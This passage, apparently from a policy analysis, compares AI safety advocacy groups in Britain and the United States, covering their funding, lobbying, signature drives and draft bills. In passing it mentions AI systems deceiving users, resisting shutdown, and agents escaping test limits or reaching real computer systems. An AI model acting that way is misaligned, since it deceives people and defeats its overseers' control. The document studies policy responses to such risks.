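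Some individual donors had already moved towards advocacy. *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (2024) considered policy work more promising than technical research on making AI safe, and was most optimistic about advocacy for regulation to slow or pause AI development. The dispute continued after the Center closed. A later post, *Stop donating to AI safety research*, listed Coefficient Giving's policy grants. A reader pointed out that the list omitted several 2025 grants of more than $1 million, to recipients such as the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Center for a New American Security. The author replied that these all seemed to be 501(c)(3) groups. Large donors did fund policy work, but much of it could legally include only limited lobbying.

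### Execution, timing and dependence

Several people familiar with the funders told Williams that the Center's own shortcomings had mattered more than any general dislike of advocacy, and he came to give those shortcomings more weight than he had at first. The error they mentioned most was hiring too quickly. Some employees did not suit their roles, and the team lacked technical expertise. Its members also disagreed about strategy, which contributed to two founders' early departures. Other advocacy groups started in the same period without obvious money trouble, so the general shortage of funds can't be the whole explanation.

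The Center's timing was also poor. It opened just after the alarm about AI in spring 2023, published its bill ten months later and completed its team in the month President Trump returned to office. In May 2025, as the Center's money ran out, the House passed the ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Shortly afterwards, Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* (2025) reported that the AI Safety Institute would be renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Center for AI Policy wanted a federal office with the power to block AI models, and it had few likely allies in the majority.

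Green-Lowe did not expect Congress to pass the Center's bill soon. He wanted to have a finished plan and trusted contacts ready when Congress became willing to act. The Center needed enough money to last until then, but it had no guaranteed income. At its 2025 rate of spending, it would have needed about $2.4 million to keep operating from the end of May 2025 until the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus began in November 2026.

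Dependence on a few donors therefore best explains why the Center closed when it did, though weak execution helps explain why those donors chose other groups. The Center appealed to the public for donations only when it had about a month's money left. Williams thought it should have engaged earlier with the effective altruist community, which might have revealed its critics' doubts while it still had time to answer them. Small donors probably would not have covered its budget of $1.6 million a year.

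### What survived

Green-Lowe encouraged his staff to look for other jobs once the money began to run out, and he offered to return if funding appeared. Williams collected the Center's internal documents for any successor and planned to donate to the Secure AI Project, which works on state bills. He knew of no other advocacy group still developing a comprehensive bill of the same strength.

The Center's central proposal has since reappeared in Congress. The Great American AI Act, the compromise draft of June 2026, would require regular audits of four leading developers. No public evidence shows that its drafters drew on the Center's bill, and audits had other advocates, including AVERI, a research institute devoted to them. The Center wanted audits backed by a federal office that could stop a release, while the 2026 draft would require audits in exchange for pre-emption.

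## ControlAI: telling lawmakers about extinction risk one by one

ControlAI is a London non-profit that campaigns to prevent the development of superintelligence. Its staff meet legislators individually, tell them that leading experts think AI could cause human extinction, and ask them to take a public position. They began in the British Parliament in 2024 and now also work in Canada, Germany and the United States. Unlike the Center for AI Policy, ControlAI openly calls for a ban. In September 2026, a British MP introduced a bill ControlAI had drafted to impose one.

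The group had between 9 and 15 full-time employees in 2025 and early 2026, about three of whom focused on British parliamentarians. Leticia García Martínez, who leads that work, gives the fullest account of the team's methods in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*.

### The five steps

ControlAI's strategy, the Direct Institutional Plan, is to explain the danger of superintelligence to everyone who takes part in democratic decisions and ask each of them to take a public stance on it. For British parliamentarians, the plan has five steps.

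ControlAI knew nobody in Parliament, so its staff approached as many members as they could. Those who agree to meet get a briefing, usually from two people. García Martínez gave 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026. About 42% were for members of the House of Commons, 35% for peers and 22% for members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Many of those briefed were surprised to learn that when an AI system deceives its users or resists being shut down, no engineer has programmed it to do so.

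ControlAI then asks the parliamentarian to sign a statement of three short paragraphs. The first says that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of AI companies want the world to give priority to "the risk of extinction from AI". The second contrasts useful, specialised AI with superintelligence, which it says would endanger national and global security. The third calls on the UK to deliver on "its promise to introduce binding regulation" of the most powerful systems, but the statement does not mention a ban. Labour made the promise of regulation in its 2024 election manifesto.

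The fourth step is for supporters to speak publicly, in an article, a speech or a question to a minister. For example, LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) called for the promised AI bill to make the pursuit of superintelligence illegal, which goes well beyond the statement. The last step is parliamentary action, such as a debate, an amendment or a bill. ControlAI offers advice and drafting for this step.

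García Martínez learned to mention these later steps early in meetings. One parliamentarian had interrupted her halfway through an explanation to ask what a single legislator could do about such a large problem, since awareness alone would not fix it.

ControlAI wants the danger to become common knowledge, so that each legislator knows that colleagues know about it too. Public signatures help because other members can see them. Hall and Deardorff would not expect lobbyists to approach so many uncommitted legislators, but a group with a new issue does not yet know who its allies are. In effect, ControlAI uses the first three steps to find allies and the last two to give them an ordinary legislative subsidy.

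### The word "extinction"

Before the campaign had any supporters, ControlAI showed its statement to several MPs and parliamentary staff. They all predicted that nobody would sign a text containing the word "extinction". García Martínez admits she sometimes thought they were right. The team kept the word because the experts themselves used it to describe the risk, and because she wants much more evidence to change a central message than a minor one. By February 2026, more than 100 parliamentarians had signed.

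The advisers' prediction was clearly wrong. However, the wording makes the statement easier to sign than they may have thought. It attributes the warning to scientists and executives, so a signatory can endorse it without personally predicting extinction. ControlAI has shown that lawmakers will sign a statement that includes the word "extinction", but not that the word helped, because no one knows how many would have signed a version without it.

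### How support grew

García Martínez divides the growth into three stages. The first 10 supporters were the hardest to find, because they had no colleagues' names to reassure them and the team was still learning how to explain the problem. From 10 to about 40 or 50, support grew steadily as the team gave more briefings. After that it grew faster. Supporters introduced their colleagues, meetings became easier to arrange, and more constituents wrote to their MPs with ControlAI's email tool.

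She also credits two outside causes: sexualised deepfakes, which had led some parliamentarians to doubt that existing law was adequate, and the visible pace of AI development. A member's party affected how meetings went less than she had expected. Their background, such as a career in computing or an interest in environmental problems, mattered more.

About 48.5% of the parliamentarians who met ControlAI and did not already support its campaign went on to sign. By 5 May 2026 ControlAI had 125 signatories and had held more than 160 meetings. If 48.5% of 160 meetings produced a signature, they would account for about 78 of the 125, and the true number is probably lower because some meetings were follow-ups. At least a third of the signatories therefore seem to have joined by another route, which fits García Martínez's account of support spreading between colleagues. ControlAI supporters estimate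 that constituents' emails account for only five to ten of them. The conversion rate would also be lower among parliamentarians in general, because those who accept a meeting about AI are likely to be more interested in the subject.

Recruitment may since have slowed. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, posting as Andrea (2026), reported more than 110 British supporters as of January 2026. An increase from 110 to 125 by early May is about five a month, below the campaign's average of nearly eight. At the end of July, Ahmed (2026) still put the total at "more than 125" in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* By then the team was also working on an amendment and a bill, so it may have had less time to seek new signatures.

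### Eight other campaigns

lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, written with a co-author in May 2026, compares the campaign with eight other British ones. Both authors have close ties to ControlAI, and they took their figures for it from its own report and staff.

They calculate that 125 signatories in 16 months is about 94 a year, or 31 for each of the three staff members. But 32 of the signatories sit in the devolved legislatures, and most of the other campaigns counted only MPs and peers. The 93 signatories at Westminster alone work out to about 70 a year, or 23 per staff member.

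The table shows the same calculation for the other campaigns. The last column uses the authors' estimates of how many full-time staff each campaign had for parliamentary work.

| Campaign | What it asked for | Supporters | Time | Per year | Per staff member per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, all signatories | Signature on the statement | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | 94 | 31 |
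| ControlAI, Westminster only | The same | 93 MPs and peers | 16 months | 70 | 23 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask (2005) | Signature on a motion for a binding climate law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 118 | 6–12 |
| People's Pledge (2011) | Support for a referendum on EU membership | 87 MPs | 12 months | 87 | 17–29 |
| Zero Hour (2020) | Support for the Climate and Nature Bill | 246 MPs and peers | 5.5 years | 45 | 22–45 |
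| Net Zero Scrutiny Group (2022) | Signature on letters against net zero policies | About 50 MPs | 3 years | 17 | 8–33 |
| Conservative Environment Network (2010) | Agreement with broad environmental principles | 130 MPs at its peak | 15 years | 9 | 2–3 |
| Results UK (1986) | Membership of all-party groups on development | 375 parliamentarians | 40 years | 9 | 1–2 |
| Palestine Solidarity Campaign (2025) | Signature on an online pledge | 1,152 local councillors | 2 months | Not comparable | Not comparable |
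| Greenpeace's Climate Vote (2023) | Promise to vote with the climate in mind | 223,737 voters | 12 months | Not comparable | Not comparable |

ControlAI was fast by this standard, but not clearly the most efficient. Although lgonza and the co-author write that it won more endorsements per staff member than Zero Hour, their own estimate of one or two parliamentary staff at Zero Hour gives that campaign 22 to 45 endorsements per staff member. That range includes ControlAI's figure of 31 and is almost entirely above its Westminster figure of 23. In ControlAI's favour, Zero Hour also had some 75,000 registered supporters to press MPs, and the staff numbers leave out their work.

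The recruitment rate also depends on the starting date. The comparison starts in December 2024, but García Martínez says the team began briefing parliamentarians and asking for signatures in September 2024. With that earlier start, ControlAI's rate is about 75 supporters a year, or 56 at Westminster. Yearly averages also make long campaigns look slow. Results UK mainly maintains relationships, so its average over 40 years is a poor guide to how quickly it could recruit for a new cause.

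The campaigns asked for different things. Joining a caucus or signing a motion requires almost nothing of an MP, and the authors rate ControlAI's request as more demanding. That seems a little generous, because ControlAI's statement names no bill and, for a Labour MP, repeats the party's own manifesto, while Zero Hour asked members to back a particular bill. ControlAI's subject was unusual, however. The authors found only one sitting legislator anywhere, the American congressman Ted Lieu, who had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI before the campaign began. The People's Pledge, by contrast, started with 61% public support for a referendum, and Boris Johnson signed within ten days.

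The authors accept that collecting signatures is not the same as changing policy. The government announced a climate bill 18 months after the Big Ask began, and the bill became law in 2008. The People's Pledge contributed to the referendum on EU membership. ControlAI has had no comparable success. Its support may last longer than that of the Conservative Environment Network, which fell from more than 130 MPs to 49 after the 2024 election. ControlAI's supporters come from several parties, and nearly half of those at Westminster are peers, who do not face elections.

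### Debates, an amendment and a bill

The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence in January 2026. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, opened the 29 January debate by asking what plans the government had for an international moratorium. He thanked ControlAI for its support, according to the record at Parallel Parliament (2026). This is better evidence of influence than the Center for AI Policy could offer for its edits to bills, because the legislator named the group in public.

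On 18 March a group of MPs proposed an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP and signatory, drafted it with ControlAI's help, and 11 MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru co-sponsored it. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency that threatened critical infrastructure, national security or human life on a large scale. The minister would also have to report on possible causes of such an emergency, including superintelligence. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says the amendment could put the first definition of superintelligence into law. The Commons had not considered the amendment by early May.

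On 8 September, Sobel proposed a ban, a much larger request than emergency powers. He introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech for a new law. Parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg had helped with the text, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*.

The full draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines superintelligence by what it could do. An AI system qualifies if it can seriously damage British security because it is able to overpower, evade or subvert the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Nobody could safely test for this after building such a system, so the draft also covers three kinds of precursor:

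- resources, which must include the computing power used for AI;
- skills, namely cyberattack, harmful manipulation of people, the acquisition of money and the development of dangerous technology;
- "accelerants", which must include the automation of AI research.

Anyone who intentionally or recklessly developed superintelligence would commit an offence, and so would anyone who intentionally automated AI research. Individuals could face life in prison. Companies could face a fine of £18 million or 10% of their worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and a court would order the models destroyed. A minister could also issue emergency directions lasting up to six months, even to a developer that had broken no rule. The government would have to seek a worldwide ban by treaty.

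The precursor rules would make the bill much broader than its title. If a general-purpose model became much better at hacking as a side effect of training, the law would presume that its developer had run a substantial risk of helping to create superintelligence. A court would then decide whether a reasonable developer would have gone ahead. AI companies already use AI to build their next models, so part of the ban would apply to current practice. The draft exempts work done wholly outside the UK, and most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so Google DeepMind, which is based in London, would have the most to lose.

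The bill has little chance of becoming law. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that bills from individual members very rarely pass, because they lack parliamentary time and government support. One parliamentarian argued in PoliticsHome that such a bill might not produce an international agreement by itself but would force the government to confront the threat.

Three days after Sobel's speech, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that they included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. The group also asked Burnham to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement.

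### Canada, Germany and the United States

ControlAI has repeated the method abroad with very few staff. By March 2026 it had briefed 279 lawmakers across all the countries where it works. Its one employee in Canada met 100 of them in about nine months. The Canadian Parliament then held a series of hearings on AI risk and superintelligence. According to Andrea, the witnesses included Miotti and people from two older organisations concerned with extinction risk: Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. ControlAI also has one employee in Germany, where the work is at an earlier stage.

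ControlAI, with the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff in the United States, met 18 members of Congress, and staff in more than 90 congressional offices, over about nine months. More than 30,000 people in the US and UK have used its online tools to send their lawmakers over 160,000 messages. British subscribers account for only about 10,000 emails, so most of the messages appear to have come from Americans.

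In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar also proposed a ban on superintelligence, along with a pause on advanced AI and prison sentences of up to 20 years for violators, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). ControlAI has said it works with legislators in other countries on similar bans, but how much it contributed to this one is unclear.

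### The British government's response

The government has begun to discuss the subject but has refused the bill. On 7 September, the day before Sobel's speech, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, made a statement about several incidents that summer in which AI agents had escaped the limits of a test or reached real computer systems. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) acknowledged a possible risk to public safety and national security if AI capabilities advanced faster than the means to control them. He announced no AI bill, pointing instead to existing cyber security work and to £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biosecurity and one on responding to incidents with AI agents.

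After the letter from MPs and peers, the government said Sobel's bill was not the right approach. On 23 September Narayan (2026) told the chair of a Commons committee that he was still considering the full range of possible interventions.

At the Labour Party conference, Narayan went further and claimed that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports his argument that Britain lacks the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, and that its copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model. He therefore saw no need to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, replied that the copyright claim overstated the law. A developer may train a model on material that it owns or has licensed. One that uses unlicensed material risks a civil claim from the owners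 but probably not a criminal charge.

Parliament had scheduled the bill's second reading, the first full debate on its principles, for 13 November. On 19 November, Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP and another signatory, was due to lead a debate on advanced AI. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, calls it the first on the subject in the Commons chamber, which suggests MPs had not debated the bill on the 13th. Lake planned to ask for binding rules on the most powerful systems and limits on "runaway machine intelligence".

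The most important change came on 30 November, when Burnham told a committee of MPs that humans had to remain in control of AI. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) gives the transcript. Burnham proposed four principles for the G20: control at every level; openness about risks, with rapid reports of incidents; independent checks on developers, perhaps by experts inside their laboratories; and the use of AI for good. None of them is a ban, and the independent checks are closer to what the Center for AI Policy wanted than to ControlAI's bill.

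Burnham attributed his new position to a warning from the government's AI Security Institute and to conversations with other leaders and with AI companies, some of which had told him intervention was needed. ControlAI may have made the announcement easier by briefing the prime minister's office and spending two years making the subject familiar to MPs. But the summer's incidents and the Institute's letter would probably have put AI on his agenda anyway.

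### Whether asking for a ban ends meetings

ControlAI's record seems to contradict Green-Lowe's experience at the Center for AI Policy, where mentioning a ban ended meetings. But the two organisations worked under such different conditions that both may be right.

This request is easier to make in Britain, where most of the companies that a ban would hurt are foreign and a backbencher who signs a statement puts few local jobs at risk. In the United States, a ban would threaten some of the country's most valuable companies, which employ hundreds of lobbyists.

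The timing also differed. The Center closed in June 2025, before British MPs began calling for a prohibition that December and before ControlAI's bill, which followed a summer of alarming incidents. Green-Lowe might have had a warmer reception in the autumn of 2026, when Sanders and Casar were promoting their own ban.

ControlAI also gave 126 of García Martínez's 140 introductory briefings to parliamentarians themselves, while the Center mostly met congressional staff. A member can decide during the meeting to take a political risk, but an assistant has to relay the idea to someone else and has good reason to leave out anything that might sound foolish. The staff and MPs who warned ControlAI about the word "extinction" may have been trying to avoid the same embarrassment.

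The biggest difference is probably the first request. ControlAI began with a statement about regulation and moved on to prohibition as parliamentarians learned about the issue. Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door technique. In *Compliance Without Pressure* (1966), Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked Californian householders to put a large, ugly road-safety sign in their front gardens. About 17% of those asked nothing beforehand agreed, compared with 76% of those who had first accepted a small sign on the same subject. Later studies have mostly found weaker effects, and politicians have more practice than householders at refusing requests.

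The letter to Burnham is a rough test of the second request. About 70 people signed it, roughly three-quarters as many as the 93 at Westminster who had signed the milder statement by May. The two lists may not contain the same people, and the summer's events will have changed some minds. Still, support for a ban extended well beyond a handful of enthusiasts. But some supporters have other priorities. Luciana Berger, the peer who leads the campaign in Parliament, told Ahmed she would count serious investment in British AI as success, along with formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat and "guardrails".

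ControlAI's American work is the closest match to the Center's. Its staff reached about 100 congressional offices a year per full-time employee, while the Center's two lobbyists each averaged roughly 100 meetings a year, including repeat visits. A public commitment to a ban evidently does not keep a group out of congressional offices. But these figures count meetings, not supporters, and don't measure whether the conversation went badly once someone mentioned the ban.

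ControlAI could settle the question with an experiment, randomly choosing which lawmakers heard about a ban in the first meeting and which heard only about regulation, and comparing how many in each group gave their support. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 48.5% to 35%, it would need about 210 lawmakers in each group. That is more than it had briefed in all countries by March 2026. Until someone runs such a trial, the evidence supports the narrow advice that a group that wants a ban can say so openly, but will probably do better if it first asks legislators to sign something milder.

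### The radical flank effect

A group with a strong demand can also change the prospects of groups that ask for less, which sociologists call the radical flank effect. It is positive when moderates look more reasonable by comparison, or when officials make a deal with them to keep the radicals out. It is negative when the public or officials judge the whole movement by its most extreme members.

The classic evidence comes from the American civil rights movement. Herbert Haines's *Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights* (1984) tracked donations to the main organisations from 1957 to 1970. Outside money for moderate groups rose sharply as other groups became more militant and riots broke out in the cities. The timing fits the idea that militancy helped the moderates, though their own campaigns had also made them better known. But Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock's *Do Contemporaneous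 Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?* (2015) found that armed groups did not generally help unarmed movements against governments and tended to reduce participation in them.

More recently, Markus Ostarek and colleagues tested the effect on public opinion in *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (2024). They surveyed the same people before and after Just Stop Oil, a British protest group, disrupted London's orbital motorway for a week. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth.

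*Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people in total. Participants read about a moderate group and a second group in the same movement. The second group was radical in some versions and not in others. Participants viewed the moderate group more favourably when the second group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, but not when only its agenda was radical.

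This distinction matters for ControlAI, which uses conventional tactics to pursue a radical demand. Its staff wear suits, have coffee with MPs and help to draft amendments. The experiments therefore give little reason to expect that its call for a ban will make the public like moderate AI groups more. But they measured public opinion, and a minister may react differently, because one who faces 70 colleagues in favour of a ban has a practical reason to offer them a weaker measure.

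Burnham's four principles could be an offer of that kind, although the Institute's warning explains them at least as well. Narayan's remarks in the autumn suggest the effect could also be negative. The loudest demand was for a ban on superintelligence, so he could answer that Britain already had one and needed no bill. Groups that wanted audits or compulsory incident reports then had to explain that copyright law provides neither.

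## Americans for Responsible Innovation: a former congressman and a broad agenda

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) is a Washington advocacy group that works on most of the public disputes about AI, including harm to children, threats to jobs, exports of advanced chips and the loss of human control over AI systems. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, and Eric Gastfriend, a health technology entrepreneur, founded it in late 2023. Like the Center for AI Policy, it is a 501(c)(4) that lobbies Congress. The Center ran out of money, but ARI grew from eight employees in 2024 to a team of 38 by October 2026.

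### Access through people who knew Congress

Carson served two terms in the House and later became Under Secretary of the Army. In that job, he came to think that AI would transform warfare. According to Axios' *New approach to regulating AI* (2024), ChatGPT's release led him to build a bipartisan team outside Silicon Valley to advise Washington on AI's effects on civilian life. When ARI launched publicly in March 2024, Axios wrote that it filled "a new niche" because it wanted comprehensive AI rules but represented neither industry nor a party.

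ARI's first proposals adapted rules that legislators already knew. An oversight board would check the quality of outside AI audits, as an existing board does for public company audits. Customer checks borrowed from banking would limit who could use American cloud computing to train AI models. Democracies would coordinate their AI supply chains through an arrangement based on the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which dates from the Cold War. A legislator who has worked on banking can follow the case for customer checks without learning how a language model works.

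At first Carson, who was president of the University of Tulsa, worked for ARI unpaid for about ten hours a week, according to its 2024 tax return, republished by Siviq, a database of non-profits. ARI hired people with more recent government contacts than his. Its lobbying report for the third quarter of 2024 lists Doug Calidas, a former chief of staff to Senator Amy Klobuchar, and Satya Thallam, who had worked at the White House budget office and for a Senate committee (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2024). ARI paid Calidas $463,054 that year, enough to run the Center for AI Policy for more than three months, and paid two outside lobbying firms another $467,500.

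Carson left the university in May 2025 to lead ARI full time. In Roll Call's *Brad Carson’s latest role puts him in the fight over AI* (2026), he described members of Congress as "overwhelmed by the sheer number of issues" and their staff as a very important audience for his work. Hall and Deardorff likewise describe legislators who lack time more than conviction.

The *Team* page of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) includes former aides to Democratic and Republican senators, several former Pentagon officials and a former adviser at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers US export controls. Few of the people on it are AI researchers. ARI draws its technical authority more from outside advisers, such as the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Scott Aaronson, who have no formal say in its decisions.

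### Why ARI works on so much at once

In *Announcing Americans for Responsible Innovation*, Carson and Gastfriend (2024) named three areas of work: current harms, such as algorithmic bias; national security, including export controls; and "emerging risks", which they described only as threats that had begun to appear and might develop unpredictably. They did not mention extinction. ARI has since added jobs, data centres and children's safety to its agenda, and it has lobbied on the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a law against publishing intimate images, including deepfakes, without consent.

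Carson thinks these subjects belong together. He told Roll Call that bias, dangers to children and students' reliance on chatbots all damage democratic institutions, which will then be less able to deal with AI that escapes human control. This argument is hard to test, and a donor who cares only about extinction could reasonably ask whether work on students' use of chatbots is a good way to prevent it.

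A broad agenda gives the group more opportunities to testify before Congress. On 18 March 2026 the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing on Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Carson (2026), in *Testimony of Brad R. Carson*, argued that the law should not protect AI companies from liability for their own models' output. He also warned against pre-emption, saying that Congress had given a young industry broad immunity in 1996 and had found it nearly impossible to change the law since. The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, is a leading supporter of pre-emption. A group that worked only on extinction risk would probably not have been invited to testify at that hearing.

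### Money

ARI reported revenue of $5.2 million in 2024 and spent $2.6 million, but it ended the year with only about $265,000 in cash and savings, enough for about five weeks. Another $3.1 million of its assets was money that donors had promised but not yet paid. The Center for AI Policy had enough money for about the same number of weeks when it appealed to the public for money in May 2025.

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, granted ARI $3 million over two years, which probably accounts for most of the pledged money. Open Philanthropy also gave the same amount to the Center for Responsible Innovation, a sister organisation that does research and education.

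Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) names its main supporters, which the law does not generally require of a 501(c)(4). Its *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction* lists Coefficient Giving, Omidyar Network (the philanthropy of eBay's founder), Inclusive Abundance Action and several individuals, including both ARI founders, but does not give amounts. ARI refuses money from companies and sources outside the United States.

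Legis1, a political data service, puts ARI's federal lobbying spending at $2.81 million from April 2024 to about the spring of 2026. Meta spent twice as much in the third quarter of 2026 alone. In January 2026 ARI hired a fourth outside firm, whose two lobbyists on the account had no experience in Congress. Legis1 interprets this as a sign that ARI values technical knowledge over contacts. Legis1's figures for individual firms should be treated with some caution. It reports that Navigators Global received $140,000 in all, but ARI's tax return shows $240,000 for 2024.

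### Dividing the work with a stricter group

The Center for AI Policy left two moderate proposals largely to other groups. One was more money for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops voluntary standards for AI. The other was a public computing service, the National AI Research Resource, which would let academics test AI models at government expense. Green-Lowe wrote that ARI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy had "staked out these topics as more central to their brand" and so were better placed to advance them. He thought such bills would pass once Congress got round to them, whatever the Center did.

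ARI's records fit this account, at least for NIST. ARI called for more NIST funding at its launch, and its lobbying report from late 2024 covers the spending bills that fund the Commerce Department, NIST's parent. Congress has to pass spending bills every year, so advocates can repeat a failed funding request the next year. A new system of regulation, by contrast, usually needs its own bill.

The table applies niche theory to the two groups, with the resources on which each depended in 2024 and early 2025.

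| Resource | Center for AI Policy | ARI | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy demand | Compulsory audits and a federal office that could block a model | Money for federal standards and public computing; rules adapted from other industries | Small |
| Issues | Catastrophic risk | Emerging risks, current harms, national security | Partial |
| Officials | Mainly congressional staff | Mainly congressional staff | Large |
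| Large donors | Open Philanthropy declined | Open Philanthropy gave $3 million | Large |

Green-Lowe does not mention any agreement between the groups. He saw what ARI was known for and put most of his effort elsewhere. The Center still organised an open letter supporting moderate bills, and ARI's proposed auditing board resembled part of the Center's plan.

The arrangement was useful to congressional offices, because those that wanted a modest first step and those that wanted a strict law could each find a group to help. Donors may have seen two groups that visited the same staff as duplicates, and ARI was the safer choice because it had experienced lobbyists and requests that Congress might grant within a year.

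### Bringing other people's names

ARI has repeatedly gathered support from people who have more influence with Congress than it does. After the House passed its ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws in 2025, ARI publicised a protest letter from 260 state legislators, of whom 130 were Republicans and 129 Democrats. A later letter opposing pre-emption in the annual defence bill had 280 signatories from 43 states, by ARI's count. Only 103 were Republicans, a fall from half to 37%, perhaps because Republican leaders in Washington were by then pressing harder for pre-emption.

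In June 2026 ARI and the Alliance for Secure AI organised a third letter, from more than 200 state legislators, against the pre-emption in the Great American AI Act. Lori Trahan, one of the draft's two sponsors, represents a Massachusetts district. ARI and its partners collected thousands of petitions from voters in the state and held a press conference with union leaders, civil rights campaigners and child safety advocates.

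The following month Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to Route Fifty's *AI safety advocacy group launches new state-level effort*, they had narrowed the pre-emption after critics called it too broad. The pre-emption now covered mainly state rules on catastrophic risk, such as audits and incident reports. ARI was one of many critics, and House Democrats had rejected the draft before ARI's petition drive could have had much effect. But the campaign put pressure on the sponsor most likely to respond to it.

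### From incentives to binding rules

In his March testimony, Carson proposed encouraging AI audits without requiring them. The government would favour audited companies when it bought AI and would give them some legal protection. The only compulsory measure he suggested for companies was liability insurance.

On 10 August, ARI published a stricter plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), which proposes binding federal rules for a handful of wealthy frontier developers. These developers would also have to keep the government confidentially informed about their automation of AI research. A company that met the federal rules would be treated as meeting any state rule that was no stricter, but states could still set stricter rules. The system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, a precaution Williams had also recommended after the Center for AI Policy closed.

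On 16 September, ARI and 19 other organisations wrote to the Senate's party leaders, John Thune and Chuck Schumer. The signatories of the letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published, set three minimum conditions for any federal law on frontier AI:

- The government, and not the companies, must set mandatory and enforceable safety standards for advanced AI.
- Independent evaluators must examine advanced models and their development, whether or not the companies agree.
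- Federal rules must be a floor, so that states remain free to add stricter ones.

The signatories include Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm, and Common Sense Media, which advises parents on children's media. The progressive groups Public Citizen and Demand Progress Action also signed, as did the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Five people signed as individuals, including Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's frontier AI law, and Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. All of them endorsed a warning that frontier AI poses "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks", language that ARI had avoided at its launch.

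Such a list shows congressional staff at a glance who supports a proposal. But signing a letter takes an organisation little effort, and this list leans left. It includes no trade union, although union leaders had appeared at ARI's press conference in June.

ARI attributes its stricter demands to events. In *Americans for Responsible Innovation Releases Framework for Federal AI Governance*, Rocco linked the August plan to cyber incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and the September letter cites the summer's incidents and several whistleblowers. These events clearly affected the timing and tone of the demands, but a federal plan takes a while to prepare, so ARI had probably begun work on the August plan before most of them happened.

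Congress had also moved towards specific proposals. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI wrote in Fortune (2026) that lawmakers were "no longer debating AI governance in the abstract". Even Obernolte, a Republican who wants pre-emption, had put compulsory audits in his June draft, so a lobbyist who asked only for incentives would have been asking for less than he had offered. Carson had also argued in March that pre-emption must come only in exchange for a genuine federal framework, and binding rules specify what that framework would require.

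The Center for AI Policy's closure seems to explain little of the change, since Carson was still recommending incentives nine months later. The change may also be smaller than it looks, because the March hearing was mainly about liability and ARI had wanted an auditing board from the start. ARI still asks for less than the Center did, because neither Carson's testimony nor the September letter includes a power to block a model's release.

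The letter has not yet led to a law. In mid-November, Congress still had to choose between rival bipartisan approaches, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026).

### Adding the states

Six days before the Senate letter, ARI announced a programme to lobby in all 50 states. It plans to add a dozen staff, who will look for new AI bills, advise state legislators and respond to proposals from industry. Their subjects will include frontier AI and threats to workers, children and families.

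Carson justifies the programme in Rocco's *Americans for Responsible Innovation Launches State-Level AI Advocacy Initiative* by saying that the states "can no longer be treated as a secondary front", because companies are already investing heavily there. Legis1 counts 38 states that enacted AI laws in 2025, while Congress was mostly arguing about whether to override them. The programme also suits ARI's demand for a federal floor that states can exceed, since that floor achieves more if some states do go further.

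A dozen people cannot follow 50 legislatures closely, especially as some will work on communications and operations, and ARI began by advertising only two of the posts. But it starts with useful contacts, because hundreds of state legislators have signed the letters it promoted. Many of them have few staff, so a finished briefing or draft may be more useful to them than to a member of Congress. Encode and the Secure AI Project, two allies that signed the Senate letter, already work in the states. The three groups may divide the states or the subjects between them, but they could end up competing for the same donors.

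### Whom ARI speaks for

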